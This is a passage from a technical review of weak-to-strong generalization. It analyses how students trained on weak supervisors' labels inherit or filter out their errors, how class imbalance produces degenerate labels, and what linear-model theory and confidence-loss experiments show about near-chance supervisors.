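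**Random errors.** Suppose the student treats a group of 100 questions alike, and the true answer to all of them is "yes". On average, 55 are labelled "yes" and 45 "no". The majority label is wrong about 13% of the time in a group of 100, but less than 0.1% of the time in a group of 1,000. So with enough labels, the student can learn the right answer to each kind of question it can recognise, and reach its ceiling of 90%. It would be only 55% confident in its answers, but accuracy depends only on which answer it considers more likely.

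The difficulty is that this takes many labels. Xu and colleagues give the standard result that when a fraction η of two-class labels is flipped at random, each label is worth about (1 − 2η)² of a correct one. With η at 0.45, that is one hundredth, so 10,000 labels carry about as much information as 100 correct ones. That may be enough for a large model that already knows the task and only needs to identify it from the labels. It would be far too little to teach the task from scratch, and with repeated passes over the data the student could also memorise the wrong labels.

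The same formula helps explain why random flips did so much harm in Tao and Li's experiment. When labels are flipped at random at OPT-125M's error rate of 39.4%, each label is worth only about 4.5% as much as a correct one.

**Reproducible errors.** Suppose the supervisor answers "yes" whenever the candidate answer shares a word with the question, and this rule is right 55% of the time. The student can easily detect shared words, so it can learn the rule. The other 45% of labels are wrong, and more data only adds more wrong labels of the same kind.

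Learning the rule reduces cross-entropy loss almost 140 times as much as learning the truth. A student that gives each answer 50% has an average loss of 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2. If it knows the true answers but ignores the rule, it can lower the loss only to 0.688, by putting 55% on the true answer each time. If it follows the rule, the loss falls to zero.

A student that fully learns the supervisor's rule scores 55%, the same as the supervisor, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0. What the student learned in pretraining is its main protection against this. If it can already find the true answer easily, its accuracy may rise well above 55% before falling as it learns the rule, and stopping training before the fall would preserve some of the gain.

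**A mixture.** Suppose instead that the supervisor's rule is right 60% of the time, but a quarter of its labels are then flipped at random. The share of correct labels is

0.60 × 0.75 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.55

so these labels are exactly as accurate as the others. A student that filters out the random flips and copies the rule scores 60%. It gains 5 points over its supervisor without correcting a single error in the rule.

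| Source of the errors | Label accuracy | Student accuracy with unlimited labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips of true labels | 55% | 90% | 100% |
| A fixed rule | 55% | 55% | 0% |
| A 60% rule with random flips | 55% | 60% | 14% |

The last column assumes that the student learns everything predictable in the labels and nothing else. Under that assumption, supervisors with identical accuracy can produce any PGR from 0 to 100%. As the last row shows, a small positive score such as a PGR of 14% could mean that the student used its own knowledge to correct the supervisor, or only that it averaged out some noise.

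The student can end up worse than its supervisors. In an example by Li and Cai, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two cases, and the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

### Where a real tiny model falls

A finetuned language model computes the same probabilities every time it is given the same question, so its errors are never random like coin flips. They can only be random relative to the student, meaning that nothing the student represents would let it predict them.

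A tiny model probably makes both kinds of error. Some are likely to come from simple cues, such as length or shared words, which any larger model can detect. Others may come from accidents of its pretraining and finetuning, which a larger model may have no features to predict. The real supervisors in Burns and colleagues' experiments behaved like a mixture of the two. Their students improved at first, as students did with random flips, and later learned some of the errors, as students did with the length rule.

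None of these experiments measures the mix of errors made by a supervisor the size of GPT-2 or Pythia-70M, or how that mix changes as the supervisor shrinks. Burns and colleagues could hold accuracy fixed with the artificial labels because they chose the errors themselves. A smaller real supervisor is usually less accurate and may also rely more on simple cues, so if its student gains less, either change could be the cause.

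Goel and colleagues came closest to separating the two with real models, but they found only a correlation between dissimilar errors and larger gains. They note that showing causation would require making a model less similar to another without making it less capable, which nobody yet knows how to do.

The balance between the two kinds of error could also shift when a supervisor's accuracy is close to chance. Such a supervisor may have learned so little about the task that it gives nearly every item the same label, which is an easy pattern for the student to copy.

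## When the supervisor gives nearly everything the same label

A supervisor can give every item the same label even if nothing went wrong in its training. On a dataset where 62% of the answers are "yes", a small model that learns almost nothing about the questions can learn that "yes" is more likely. Rounding its predictions then makes them all "yes". *Degenerate labels* are the same for all or nearly all items. They can be right for most items and still carry no information about any particular one.

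### How calibration and rounding produce a single label

A calibrated supervisor is one whose confidence matches how often it is right. If it can't tell the items apart at all, it gives every item a 0.62 probability of "yes", because that is the overall share of "yes" items here. As it learns a little, its predictions spread out around 0.62, but most or all may stay above 0.5.

Before the supervisor sees an item, the odds are 62 to 38 in favour of "yes", or about 1.6 to 1. It will answer "no" only if the evidence in the item favours "no" by more than 1.6 to 1. On a balanced dataset the odds start out even, so even slight evidence decides the answer. Splitting four-option multiple-choice questions into separate yes-or-no items would create a much larger imbalance. Only a quarter of the items would be "yes", so a weak supervisor could score 75% by answering "no" every time.

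Small models can be calibrated well enough for this to happen. Burns and colleagues found that their weak labels were typically well calibrated. The rest of the mechanism is known from other areas of machine learning, where classifiers trained on imbalanced data often perform much like a baseline that always predicts the most common class (*Balancing the Scales*, 2025).

Poor calibration can have the same effect on balanced data if the supervisor is near chance. Suppose its predictions cluster around 0.53 instead of 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.02. Rounding then labels about 93% of the items "yes", because the 0.03 error in the average is larger than most predictions' distance from that average.

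### A worked example

Suppose a dataset has 100 items, 62 of them "yes", and the supervisor recognises a single cue that divides them into two groups.

| Group | Items | Truly "yes" | Truly "no" | Supervisor's probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62 | 42 | 20 | 0.68 |
| B | 38 | 20 | 18 | 0.53 |

The supervisor is calibrated, since its probabilities of 68% and 53% match the actual shares of "yes" items, 42 of 62 and 20 of 38. Its cue is also informative, because "no" items are more common in group B. But belonging to group B favours "no" by only about 1.5 to 1, which is not enough to outweigh the initial odds of 1.6 to 1 in favour of "yes". Rounding at 0.5 therefore labels all 100 items "yes".

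These labels have a raw accuracy of 62%. *Balanced accuracy* instead averages the accuracy on the two classes:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (accuracy on true "yes" items + accuracy on true "no" items)

The constant labels get every "yes" item right and every "no" item wrong, so their balanced accuracy is 50%. *Beyond Synthetic Augmentation* (2025) gives a more extreme case, in which a classifier that always answers "no" has a raw accuracy of 95% and a balanced accuracy of 50%.

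Raising the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.6 would label only group A "yes".

| Cutoff | Label for group A | Label for group B | Raw accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | yes | yes | 62% | 50% |
| 0.6 | yes | no | 60% | 57.6% |

Anyone choosing between these two sets of labels by raw accuracy would pick the useless one. Li and Cai prove that something similar can happen when several supervisors are combined for a linear student. In their construction, the student should rely on one supervisor because it would filter out most of that supervisor's error, but weighting supervisors by their own errors nearly discards that supervisor.

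### What a student learns from hard and soft labels

What the student learns depends on the labels and on which features of the items it uses. The table shows the probability of "yes" that each of two students would give after fitting the labels as well as it can. One student can detect only the supervisor's cue, and the other can detect only the true answer.

| Labels | Cue student, groups A and B | Truth student, true "yes" and true "no" items |
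|---|---|---|
| Hard, cutoff 0.5 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Hard, cutoff 0.6 | 1 and 0 | 0.68 and 0.53 |
| Soft | 0.68 and 0.53 | 0.63 and 0.61 |

With constant labels, both students can reach zero loss by ignoring the input. The large model's existing knowledge doesn't matter, because the labels would be the same whether the task was judging science answers or detecting spam. Long training on these labels could also destroy an ability the model had shown when prompted.

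Soft labels preserve the difference between the groups. The truth student gives every "yes" item a slightly higher probability than every "no" item, so it ranks them perfectly. But all the probabilities are above 0.5, so it answers "yes" to everything and scores 62%, the same as a student that learned nothing. Moving its cutoff to 0.62, the average of the soft labels, would raise its accuracy to 100%, and finding that cutoff requires no true labels.

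A student can therefore succeed without its raw accuracy showing it, and PGR computed from raw accuracy can even rank two students in the wrong order. If the ceiling is 90%, a student that always answers "yes" has a PGR of 0. A student that answers "yes" only to group A has a PGR of −7%, although it has learned something about the items.

The loss also favours the constant answer early in training. A student that gives everything 0.5 has an average loss of 0.693 on the soft labels. Giving everything 0.62 lowers the loss by 0.031. From there, learning the cue lowers it by another 0.011, while tracking the truth instead lowers it by only 0.0003. *A Theoretical and Empirical Taxonomy of Imbalance in Binary Classification* (2026) cites a similar pattern in ordinary training, where the majority class dominates the early updates and performance on the minority class drops at first.

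Early stopping could then make things worse. If the held-out weak labels used to decide when to stop all round to "yes", a student that always answers "yes" already has a perfect score, so a later version that has learned more cannot score higher.

Soft labels help only if small differences in the supervisor's confidence are meaningful. If the gap between 0.68 and 0.53 were an accident of training, preserving it would only pass on noise. In *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, Wu and Sahai (2024) analysed supervisors whose labels are close to random guessing. They conclude that their results for items with several labels at once strengthen the case for training on logits (the raw scores behind a model's probabilities) when these are available.

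### How standard experiments avoid the problem

To balance their text datasets, Burns and colleagues kept equal numbers of correct and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. If one class made up more than 55% of a dataset, they randomly dropped items from it until the two classes were the same size. In ANLI, one of their datasets, items are labeled by whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They merged the last two categories into "no", which would cover about two-thirds of the items if the three categories were equally common.

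In the worked example, balancing means dropping 24 of the 62 "yes" items. A supervisor that uses the same cue would then give group A a "yes" probability of about 0.56 and group B about 0.41. Rounding at 0.5 now labels group A "yes" and group B "no", with 57.6% accuracy. The supervisor has no more information than before, but it now performs like an ordinary near-chance supervisor instead of giving every item the same label.

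The classes can stay slightly unequal in training if none makes up more than 55% of the data, but the starting odds are then at most 1.2 to 1.

**The half-batch threshold.** The auxiliary confidence loss mixes each weak label with the student's own prediction, rounded to 0 or 1. Rounding at 0.5 would be risky here. If the student matches weak labels of 0.68 and 0.53 for the two groups, both predictions round to 1. With equal weight on the weak label and the rounded prediction, the training targets become 0.84 and 0.77. This pushes both groups towards "yes" and halves the difference between them.

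Burns and colleagues instead set the cutoff separately for each batch, so that exactly half of the predictions count as positive. If the batch were the 100 items in the example, all 50 positives would come from group A, and the target for group B would fall to about 0.27. But 12 items in group A would also count as negative. For unbalanced data, Burns and colleagues recommend calculating the positive share from the weak model's predictions. The average soft label in the example is 0.62, so exactly the items in group A would count as positive. Counting hard labels would give a share of 100%, which offers no protection.

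This threshold had little or no effect for most pairs of models and datasets, but it significantly improved results in a few settings. Burns and colleagues don't identify those settings, so it isn't clear whether they involved the smallest supervisors.

Burns and colleagues also tried simpler confidence losses that reward the student for any probability far from 0.5. These gave negative results when the training data was highly imbalanced or when used without the half-batch threshold. This is probably because such a loss pushes both 0.68 and 0.53 towards 1. However, they don't report whether the students gave the same answer to everything.

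EleutherAI used a similar threshold, the median of the latest 32 predictions, and scored its models by ROC AUC, which doesn't depend on the cutoff. A model with a high ROC AUC can still always give the same answer. In the example, the supervisor has an ROC AUC of 0.576, while the truth student has an ROC AUC of 1 even though it always answers "yes".

The supervisor used by Wen and colleagues beat random guessing. They also balanced true and false labels at every level of difficulty in their coding task, so that a model couldn't predict the label from difficulty alone.

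In reward modelling, the supervisor scores each response separately, and the label comes from the difference between the two scores. Swapping the responses therefore reverses the preference, so the supervisor can't always favour whichever response comes first. If it has learned nothing, it gives both responses about the same score, and the soft label is close to 0.5. The code that Burns and colleagues released lacks this safeguard because it turns Anthropic's preference data into single responses and has the model judge whether each was the preferred one. A model can answer "yes" every time, even though the code picks the preferred or the rejected response with equal probability, which keeps the classes about equal.

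### Direct evidence of collapse to one answer

There seem to be few direct reports of a tiny supervisor or its student giving one answer to everything. This doesn't show that such collapses are rare, because balancing prevents many of them and the usual scores don't reveal the rest. An accuracy of 50% on a balanced test could come from a constant answer or from varied guesses, and papers usually don't report how often a model answered "yes".

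The most suspicious case so far is BoolQ, where GPT-2 scored 64.9% as a supervisor and Qwen-14B barely improved on it. The released code makes class imbalance a more plausible explanation. It assigns labels by coin flip for SciQ and most of CosmosQA, but it uses BoolQ's yes and no answers without rebalancing them, then scores models by plain accuracy. The developers apparently checked the balance, because a leftover snippet loads BoolQ and prints the share of "yes" answers among 500 training items.

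If 62% of the test answers were "yes", GPT-2 could have reached 64.9% accuracy in very different ways. It could have answered "no" to only 3% of the questions and been right each time, but its balanced accuracy would then be 54% and its hard labels almost useless. Or it could have answered "no" to 38% of them, the correct share, with a balanced accuracy of about 63%. Its hard labels would then be about as informative as labels with 63% accuracy on a balanced task.

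Even in the first case, GPT-2's soft labels might have contained more information than its answers suggest. The number of "yes" answers, the balanced accuracy and the spread of the supervisor's probabilities would together show whether the labels were degenerate. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends that metric for evaluating language models that act as judges, a role close to the supervisor's here.

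### Imbalance between groups

A dataset with equal classes can still be imbalanced in another way. A set of photographs might be half cows and half camels, with nearly all the cows in pastures and nearly all the camels in deserts. A supervisor could then rely on the background, a cue that usually goes with the right answer but doesn't determine it (a *spurious correlation*). It would give both labels equally often, so its labels wouldn't be degenerate, but it would consistently mislabel the minority group, the cows in deserts and the camels in pastures.

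Liu, Dong and Lei studied this kind of imbalance in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025). They separately varied the share of minority items in the supervisor's training data and in the data it labelled for the student. In their mathematical model, which uses linear regression, a student with enough weak labels always improves on its supervisor if the two shares are equal, but may fail to improve even with unlimited labels if they differ.

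The reason is easiest to see when the two models represent the groups in unrelated ways. The part of each model's error that comes from the spurious correlation is then proportional to

supervisor: (minority share in the test − minority share in the supervisor's data)²

student: (minority share in the student's data − minority share in the supervisor's data)²

The student's term is zero when the minority group's share is the same in both training sets. Suppose instead that the share is 40% in the supervisor's training data, 10% in the student's and 50% in the test data. The supervisor's term is then 0.01 and the student's is 0.09. The student handles random label noise better, but if the groups are distinct enough, that advantage is too small to offset its larger term.

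Liu and colleagues tested the theory on four image datasets with five pretrained vision models, training only a final classification layer on each. When the supervisor had learned from balanced groups, raising the minority share in the student's data increased the student's gain over the supervisor. When the supervisor had learned from the original, heavily imbalanced groups, students still improved on it if their own data was equally imbalanced, but making that data more balanced reduced the gain.

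These results show that balancing only the student's data doesn't always help, because the supervisor's errors come from its own training data. The results are about frozen image models and imbalanced groups, so they don't show what happens when a tiny language model gives every item the majority label.

Liu and colleagues also retrained each student on the items where it was most confident, using a loss that penalises confident disagreement with a label less than cross-entropy does. This improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. When the supervisor's data was imbalanced and the student's was balanced, the selection tended to remove more of the minority items, making the student's data more like the supervisor's.

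## What theory predicts for supervisors close to guessing

Few experiments isolate a supervisor that is barely better than chance, but theorists can study one in models simple enough to analyse exactly. In most of these models, the student is linear, meaning that each item has a fixed list of features and training only sets each feature's weight. Depending on the assumptions, a student trained on almost random labels may become nearly perfect, remain at chance, or copy its supervisor exactly.

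### Gain and disagreement in regression

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied regression, where models predict a number instead of answering yes or no. They make four assumptions:

- The error is the mean squared difference between two sets of predictions, averaged over all possible items.
- The student chooses from a convex set of functions, so any weighted average of two functions in the set is also in it. Training only the last linear layer of a frozen model meets this condition.
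- The true function is in the set.
- Training finds the function in the set that is closest to the supervisor's.

They assume nothing about the supervisor, which can be arbitrarily bad. Let f be the truth, g the supervisor and s the student, and write ‖a − b‖² for the mean squared difference between a and b. Then

‖s − f‖² ≤ ‖g − f‖² − ‖s − g‖²

The student's error is at most the supervisor's error minus the disagreement between student and supervisor, which Charikar and colleagues call the misfit.

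The proof uses the geometry of projection. The student s is the point in the set closest to g. Because the set is convex and contains f, it also contains every point s + t(f − s) on the line from s to f. The squared distance from g to such a point is

‖g − s‖² − 2t⟨g − s, f − s⟩ + t²‖f − s‖²

where ⟨a, b⟩ is the average product of a and b. If ⟨g − s, f − s⟩ were positive, a small step t would bring the point closer to g than s is, which is impossible. So it is zero or negative, and the angle at s between g and f is at least a right angle. Expanding the supervisor's error around s gives

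‖g − f‖² = ‖g − s‖² + ‖s − f‖² − 2⟨g − s, f − s⟩ ≥ ‖g − s‖² + ‖s − f‖²

and rearranging this gives the result. If the set contains every linear combination of its functions, the angle is exactly a right angle and the gain equals the misfit. A student that copies perfectly has s = g, so both its misfit and its gain are zero.

Charikar and colleagues tested this by using very small transformers, with two layers and between 8 and 96 hidden units, to supervise a standard-size BERT model on predicting molecular properties. The gain closely followed the misfit. On one dataset, the student's error was 1.07 with the largest supervisor and 1.24 with the smallest. Small BERT models scoring essays showed much the same relationship between gain and misfit.

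In another test, two networks were pretrained on very little data. The two-layer network learned better features than the eight-layer one, so the smaller model was in effect the strong one.

With a limited number of labels, the guarantee has extra error terms that shrink only with the fourth root of that number. Using 10,000 times as many labels makes these terms only ten times smaller, so they could easily exceed a small gain. They also mattered in the molecule experiments, where subtracting the misfit from the supervisor's error on the solubility data gave values as low as −0.89, even though a squared error can't be negative.

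The theorem applies to a regression setting in which any disagreement with the supervisor moves the student towards the truth. It doesn't cover classification, where a student that disagrees with its supervisor on a yes-or-no question may be the one that is wrong. The language-model results only partly fit the theorem. Larger students disagreed more with their supervisors on all three of OpenAI's tasks, but PGR rose with student size only on text.

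### Near chance, the student must filter out nearly all of the error

A large reduction in squared error can also bring only a tiny gain in accuracy. Suppose the right answer to each item is the sign of a number f with a mean square of 1. The supervisor predicts g = 0.1f + u, where u is unrelated to f and has a mean square of 0.99. A linear student can represent f and part of u.

To convert this to accuracy, suppose that f and u are normally distributed. A score with a signal λ times as large as its noise then has the right sign with probability

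½ + arctan(λ)/π

Wu and Sahai also use this standard formula in their proof. The supervisor's λ is about 0.1, so it is right 53.2% of the time.

| Share of u the student can represent | Student's squared error | Gain in squared error | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.800 | 0 | 53.2% |
| Half | 1.305 | 0.495 | 54.5% |
| 10% | 0.909 | 0.891 | 59.8% |
| 1% | 0.820 | 0.980 | 75.1% |
| None | 0.810 | 0.990 | 100% |

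Filtering out half of the supervisor's noise removes more than a quarter of its squared error but adds only 1.3 points of accuracy. Even a student that filters out 99% of the noise is wrong a quarter of the time. Most of the gain in squared error requires no learning, since a student that predicted zero for every item would have a squared error of 1, compared with the supervisor's 1.8.

The same filtering produces a higher PGR when the supervisor is better. If the supervisor is right 75% of the time, removing half of its noise raises accuracy to 80.4%. With a ceiling of 100%, that is a PGR of 22%, compared with 3% for the supervisor at 53.2%. So PGR would fall towards zero as the supervisor approached chance, even if students filtered errors equally well for every supervisor.

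### When almost random labels are enough

How much a student filters out depends on its features and on how many labels it has. Wu and Sahai analysed a model in which each item has more features than there are training items. The features are all normally distributed, but a few favoured ones vary much more than the rest, and the true label is the sign of one of these. The model is a simple picture of pretraining, which makes the features that matter stand out.

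The favoured features stand out less in the supervisor than in the student. The supervisor's features are also a subset of the student's, so the student could copy the supervisor exactly, including its errors. This rules out the easy case in which those errors are random flips that the student cannot represent.

The supervisor trains on n true labels and then gives hard labels to m new items. Each model learns the smallest-weight linear rule that fits all its training labels exactly. The student therefore fits the supervisor's wrong labels too, but it can still be right on new items, an effect called benign overfitting.

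Wu and Sahai let n grow and let every other quantity grow or shrink as a fixed power of it. In the cases of interest, the supervisor's accuracy tends to 50%. The student's accuracy tends to 100% if the number of weak labels is above a threshold, and to 50% if it is below. To state the condition, let the student have n^p features, of which n^r are favoured, and let the favoured ones account for a fraction n^(−q) of the total variance. Let q′ and r′ be the same exponents for the supervisor, and let m = n^u. The student succeeds if

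u > q′ + r′ − min(1 − r, p + 1 − 2(q + r))

and ends up guessing if u is smaller than the right-hand side.

Suppose, for example, that n = 1,000 and the student has about 32 million features, 32 of which vary 1,000 times as much as the others (p = 2.5, r = 0.5, q = 1). The supervisor has a million of these features, including the same 32, but in the supervisor those 32 vary only about 8 times as much as the others (r′ = 0.5, q′ = 1.2). The threshold is then about 4,000 weak labels. If those 32 vary only twice as much in the supervisor, the threshold rises to about 16,000. These figures are rough because the theorem leaves out constant factors.

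The student succeeds because each weak label is slightly correlated with the feature that matters, while the supervisor's errors are spread over very many ordinary features. The feature that matters stands out for the student, so when the student fits the labels with small weights, it relies on that feature more than on the others. With enough labels, the signal from that feature exceeds the noise from the supervisor's errors.

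In this model, if a supervisor performs at chance, a student with the same features must too. A student with better features can sometimes beat chance, even when training on the supervisor's n true labels would have left it guessing, because there are far more weak labels than true ones. Using soft labels instead of hard ones would change the threshold by at most a constant factor.

The theorem also has an upper limit on the number of weak labels, about 32,000 in the example. The threshold approaches that limit as the supervisor's favoured features stop standing out. Wu and Sahai expect the student to imitate the supervisor if the labels far outnumber the features. They also expect imitation with fewer labels if the supervisor's errors depend on features that stand out moderately to the student, but they have not proved this.

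In simulations with n = 50, the supervisor stayed close to guessing and the student's accuracy rose gradually with the number of weak labels. Wu and Sahai don't expect a sharp jump in practice, partly because a real task rarely depends on a single favoured feature.

A linear model approximates finetuning reasonably well only if the weights barely move. No published experiment seems to have used a near-chance language model as the supervisor and increased the number of weak labels to look for a threshold. The few results with near-chance language models, possibly including GPT-2 on BoolQ, each use a single number of labels, so a student that gains nothing might have had too few labels.

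### More labels can help or hurt

The number of weak labels is also central to two other theories, but their supervisors are not close to guessing overall. *From Linear to Nonlinear* analyses a student that learns its own features. Each item contains some noise and two signals, each of which can be easy or hard. A hard signal can appear with either sign. The supervisor is a linear network, so the two signs cancel out and it guesses on items with only hard signals, but it does well on the rest. The student is a small two-layer network that can learn both kinds.

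The student learns the hard signals from items that contain one signal of each kind. The supervisor labels these correctly because of the easy signal, and the student finds that the hard signal predicts the label too. In one simulation, 30% of the items had only hard signals and the supervisor was 85.1% accurate, almost exactly what guessing on those items would give. The number of weak labels determined what happened next:

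- With 75 labels, the student memorised the noise in each item and did about as well as its supervisor on new ones.
- With 2,000, it still fitted every label, including the wrong ones, but became more accurate than its supervisor.
- With 20,000, it was nearly perfect early in training and then got worse as it learned the wrong labels.

The paper proves that the student fails with few labels, succeeds with more, and is nearly perfect at an early stopping point when labels are abundant. The paper observes that the student gets worse after that point but does not prove it. Accuracy rose and fell in a similar way among OpenAI's reward-modelling students.

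A test on altered images of handwritten digits gives weaker support. The student was 1.4 points worse than its supervisor with 500 labels, 2.4 points better with 1,000 and 0.7 points better with 2,500. Only the gain at 1,000 is clearly larger than the variation between the five runs.

This mechanism helps little when a supervisor is near chance on the whole task, because almost every item would then have to contain only hard signals. The proof requires items with both kinds of signal to be far more common than items with only hard signals.

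In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) gave the student no advantage over the supervisor. Both are linear regressions with the same p features, and both fit their training labels exactly with the smallest possible weights. The supervisor is trained on noisy true labels, and the student is trained on m of the supervisor's predictions.

If m is at least p, the labels determine every weight, so the student copies the supervisor exactly and the gain is zero. With fewer labels, the student keeps only part of what the supervisor learned, mostly along the directions in which the data varies most. This helps if the supervisor's errors lie mainly in the other directions. If the data varies equally in all directions, there is no gain, because the student loses signal and error in the same proportion.

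In one simulation with 400 features, the student did worse than its supervisor when there were fewer than about 17 labels. With more labels it did better, but the gain shrank to zero as the number of labels approached 400. The range in which the student gains can also have a gap. With a different spread of variances and noisier true labels, the student gained with one or two labels, lost with roughly 3 to 29, and gained again with more.

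| | Linear classifier with better features | Small network that learns features | Linear regression with the same features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | near chance on everything | near chance on hard items only | any level of noise |
| Student's advantage | the right feature stands out more | can learn hard signals | none |
| Few weak labels | guesses | no better than the supervisor | often worse than the supervisor |
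| More weak labels | nearly perfect | nearly perfect | better than the supervisor |
| Very many | imitation (expected, not proved) | nearly perfect, then declines | exact copy |

The regression results depend on the student having no other limit. In a second model, Zeinalpour and Najafi gave each network its own random features. The student could beat its supervisor only if it had more features. Additional labels always helped when the student had enough features, but fewer than both the number of labels and the number of input dimensions.

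The exact copying at large m may explain one result with language-model features. Burns and colleagues trained linear students on 13,000 weak labels for SciQ. The students could use every feature their supervisors used, but they barely outperformed those supervisors. If the students had fewer than 13,000 features, these theories would predict imitation. Zeinalpour and Najafi also cite a 2025 study of language-model distillation by Busbridge and colleagues. In that study, adding teacher-labelled examples eventually pushed the gain towards zero, even when the student was much more capable than the teacher.

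Stopping training early can limit the student much as a shortage of labels does. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies networks with a random, fixed first layer. In the best case, the student's error scales as the square of its supervisor's. Other stopping times and more complicated targets can give a smaller improvement or none.

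Even a quadratic improvement does little for a supervisor that has learned almost nothing. If an error of 1 means having learned nothing, squaring reduces an error of 0.01 to 0.0001 but an error of 0.9 only to 0.81. These numbers are illustrative, since the result describes how errors scale rather than their exact size.

### The errors a student can represent

In all of these models, the student gains by failing to reproduce some of the supervisor's error. Li and Cai give an exact formula for a linear student that finds the best fit to its labels under squared loss. They split the supervisor's error into a part the student can represent, e₁, and a part it can't, e₂. If A is the error the student would have after training on true labels, then

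student's error = A + ‖e₁‖²

gain over the supervisor = ‖e₂‖² − A

The student inherits e₁ in full and replaces e₂ with its own limitation, A. When A is zero, the gain equals the misfit, as in Charikar and colleagues' result. When A is larger than ‖e₂‖², the student is worse than its supervisor. Their theorem rules out this case because it assumes that the student can represent the truth.

This formula explains the example in which equally accurate supervisors lead to student errors of 3 and 6. The student can represent only one of two directions, and A is 2. The supervisors' average squared error is 5 in both cases, with 4 in one direction and 1 in the other.

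| | Error the student can represent | Error it can't represent | Supervisors' error | Student's error | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large error filtered out | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 67% |
| Large error inherited | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 + 4 = 6 | −33% |

The PGR column uses squared errors, with A as the ceiling's error. Both rows have the same supervisor error and the same ceiling, so the 100-point difference in PGR comes only from the direction of the error. Li and Cai average over two supervisors, but the arithmetic is the same for a single supervisor with these two error components. If all of a supervisor's error could lie in either direction, the student's error could be anywhere from 2 to 7.

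The formula holds only if the student finds the best fit. A student with built-in shrinkage can violate it. For example, a student that halves every label it learns from is exactly right when the supervisor's predictions are twice the true values, and wrong when the supervisor is perfect.

The prediction that students inherit only errors they can represent agrees qualitatively with the altered-label experiments, in which language models learned errors tied to prompt length but not random flips. However, Li and Cai's own experiments are all synthetic, and full finetuning changes a model's features as it trains, so the set of errors the student can represent isn't fixed.

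Even in the linear model, the supervisor's predictions on unlabelled data don't reveal this division. Li and Cai construct two possible truths with identical items, supervisor predictions and student predictions. The student's squared error is 1 higher than its supervisor's under one and 3 lower under the other, so telling the two truths apart requires some true labels.

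## Attempts to restore the gain

Burns and colleagues tried three kinds of repair, each suited to a different reason a student might fall short. If the student copies its supervisor's errors, discouraging copying should help, and if the supervisor is too far below the student, a chain of intermediate models should help. If the student barely represents the task, it may need preparation before it sees any weak labels. None of the repairs worked on all three of their tasks, and where each succeeded or failed is some of the best evidence about what went wrong on each task.

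### Rewarding the student's own confidence

The auxiliary confidence loss adds a second term to ordinary cross-entropy (CE):

loss = (1 − α) × CE(p, q) + α × CE(p, p̂)

Here q is the supervisor's probability of "yes", p is the student's, and p̂ is p rounded to 0 or 1, with each batch's median as the cutoff. This is the same as training the student on a single blended target, (1 − α)q + αp̂. Over the first 20% of training, Burns and colleagues raised α steadily from 0 to 0.75 for the largest students and to 0.5 for the others.

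Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.8, which rounds to 1. The pull toward a target is the difference between the student's probability and that target.

| α | Target | Pull on the student |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (naive finetuning) | 0.30 | 0.50 towards "no" |
| 0.25 | 0.475 | 0.325 towards "no" |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.15 towards "no" |
| 0.75 | 0.825 | 0.025 towards "yes" |

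Once α passes 0.5, the target is on the same side as the student's rounded answer, whatever the weak label is. For the largest students, this happens about 13% of the way through training. After that, a weak label can lower the student's confidence in an answer, and may push the item across the batch cutoff, but it can't directly override that answer. So the weak labels matter most at the start, when the student is learning what the task is.

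With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised median PGR on the text tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. On many datasets, the student recovered almost the whole gap. It also repeated fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, and in a few of the best settings its agreement with the supervisor was lower than its accuracy. The confidence loss also reduced the harm from training too long. For large gaps between supervisor and student, using true labels instead of weak ones to decide when to stop raised PGR by 15 points with naive finetuning, but by only about 5 with the confidence loss.

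This evidence suggests that copying is a major cause of the shortfall on text. Stronger weight decay, dropout, LoRA and averaging the student's weights over training gave no significant improvement, so general regularization isn't enough.

The loss did slightly worse than naive finetuning for smaller students, and it helped little or did harm when the gap between student and supervisor was small. That makes sense if a small student's own answers are little better than its supervisor's, because the loss then reinforces the student's mistakes. It also failed in reward modelling, where copying the supervisor's mistakes can't be the whole problem.

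*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* tested the loss with the real GPT-2 and Qwen-1.8B as supervisors and Qwen-14B as the student. It also tested a product loss, whose target is proportional to the product of the two models' probabilities (0.63 in the example above). The last column shows the paper's own method. All figures are PGR.

| Supervisor | Task | Naive | Confidence loss | Product loss | Selective method |
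|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SciQ | 46% | 61% | 59% | 65% |
| GPT-2 | CosmosQA | 21% | 27% | 28% | 35% |
| GPT-2 | BoolQ | 4% | −11% | −16% | 15% |
| Qwen-1.8B | SciQ | 45% | 59% | 58% | 71% |
| Qwen-1.8B | CosmosQA | 21% | 21% | 36% | 45% |
| Qwen-1.8B | BoolQ | 18% | 33% | 32% | 41% |

On BoolQ, the confidence loss helped the student when it learned from Qwen-1.8B's labels and hurt it when it learned from GPT-2's. The student model and the questions were the same, so the labels must account for the difference. GPT-2 may have been close to chance on BoolQ. If so, its labels would have taught the student mistakes early in training, and the loss would then have reinforced them.

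No result in the table is close to 80%. OpenAI got its large improvement with GPT-4 as the student, and Qwen-14B probably had less knowledge than GPT-4 to be confident about. EleutherAI, using an 8-billion-parameter student, found only weak evidence that the loss helps.

The selective method trains Qwen-14B to predict which questions it can answer, using true labels from ARC, a separate set of science questions. Where the predicted chance is above 80%, the method replaces the weak label with the student's own answer. It then blends the remaining weak labels with the labels of similar questions.

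Some of the benefit comes from the ARC labels themselves. With Qwen-1.8B as the supervisor, training on ARC alongside the weak labels raised PGR on SciQ from 45% to 64%, without replacing any of the weak labels.

### Taking smaller steps

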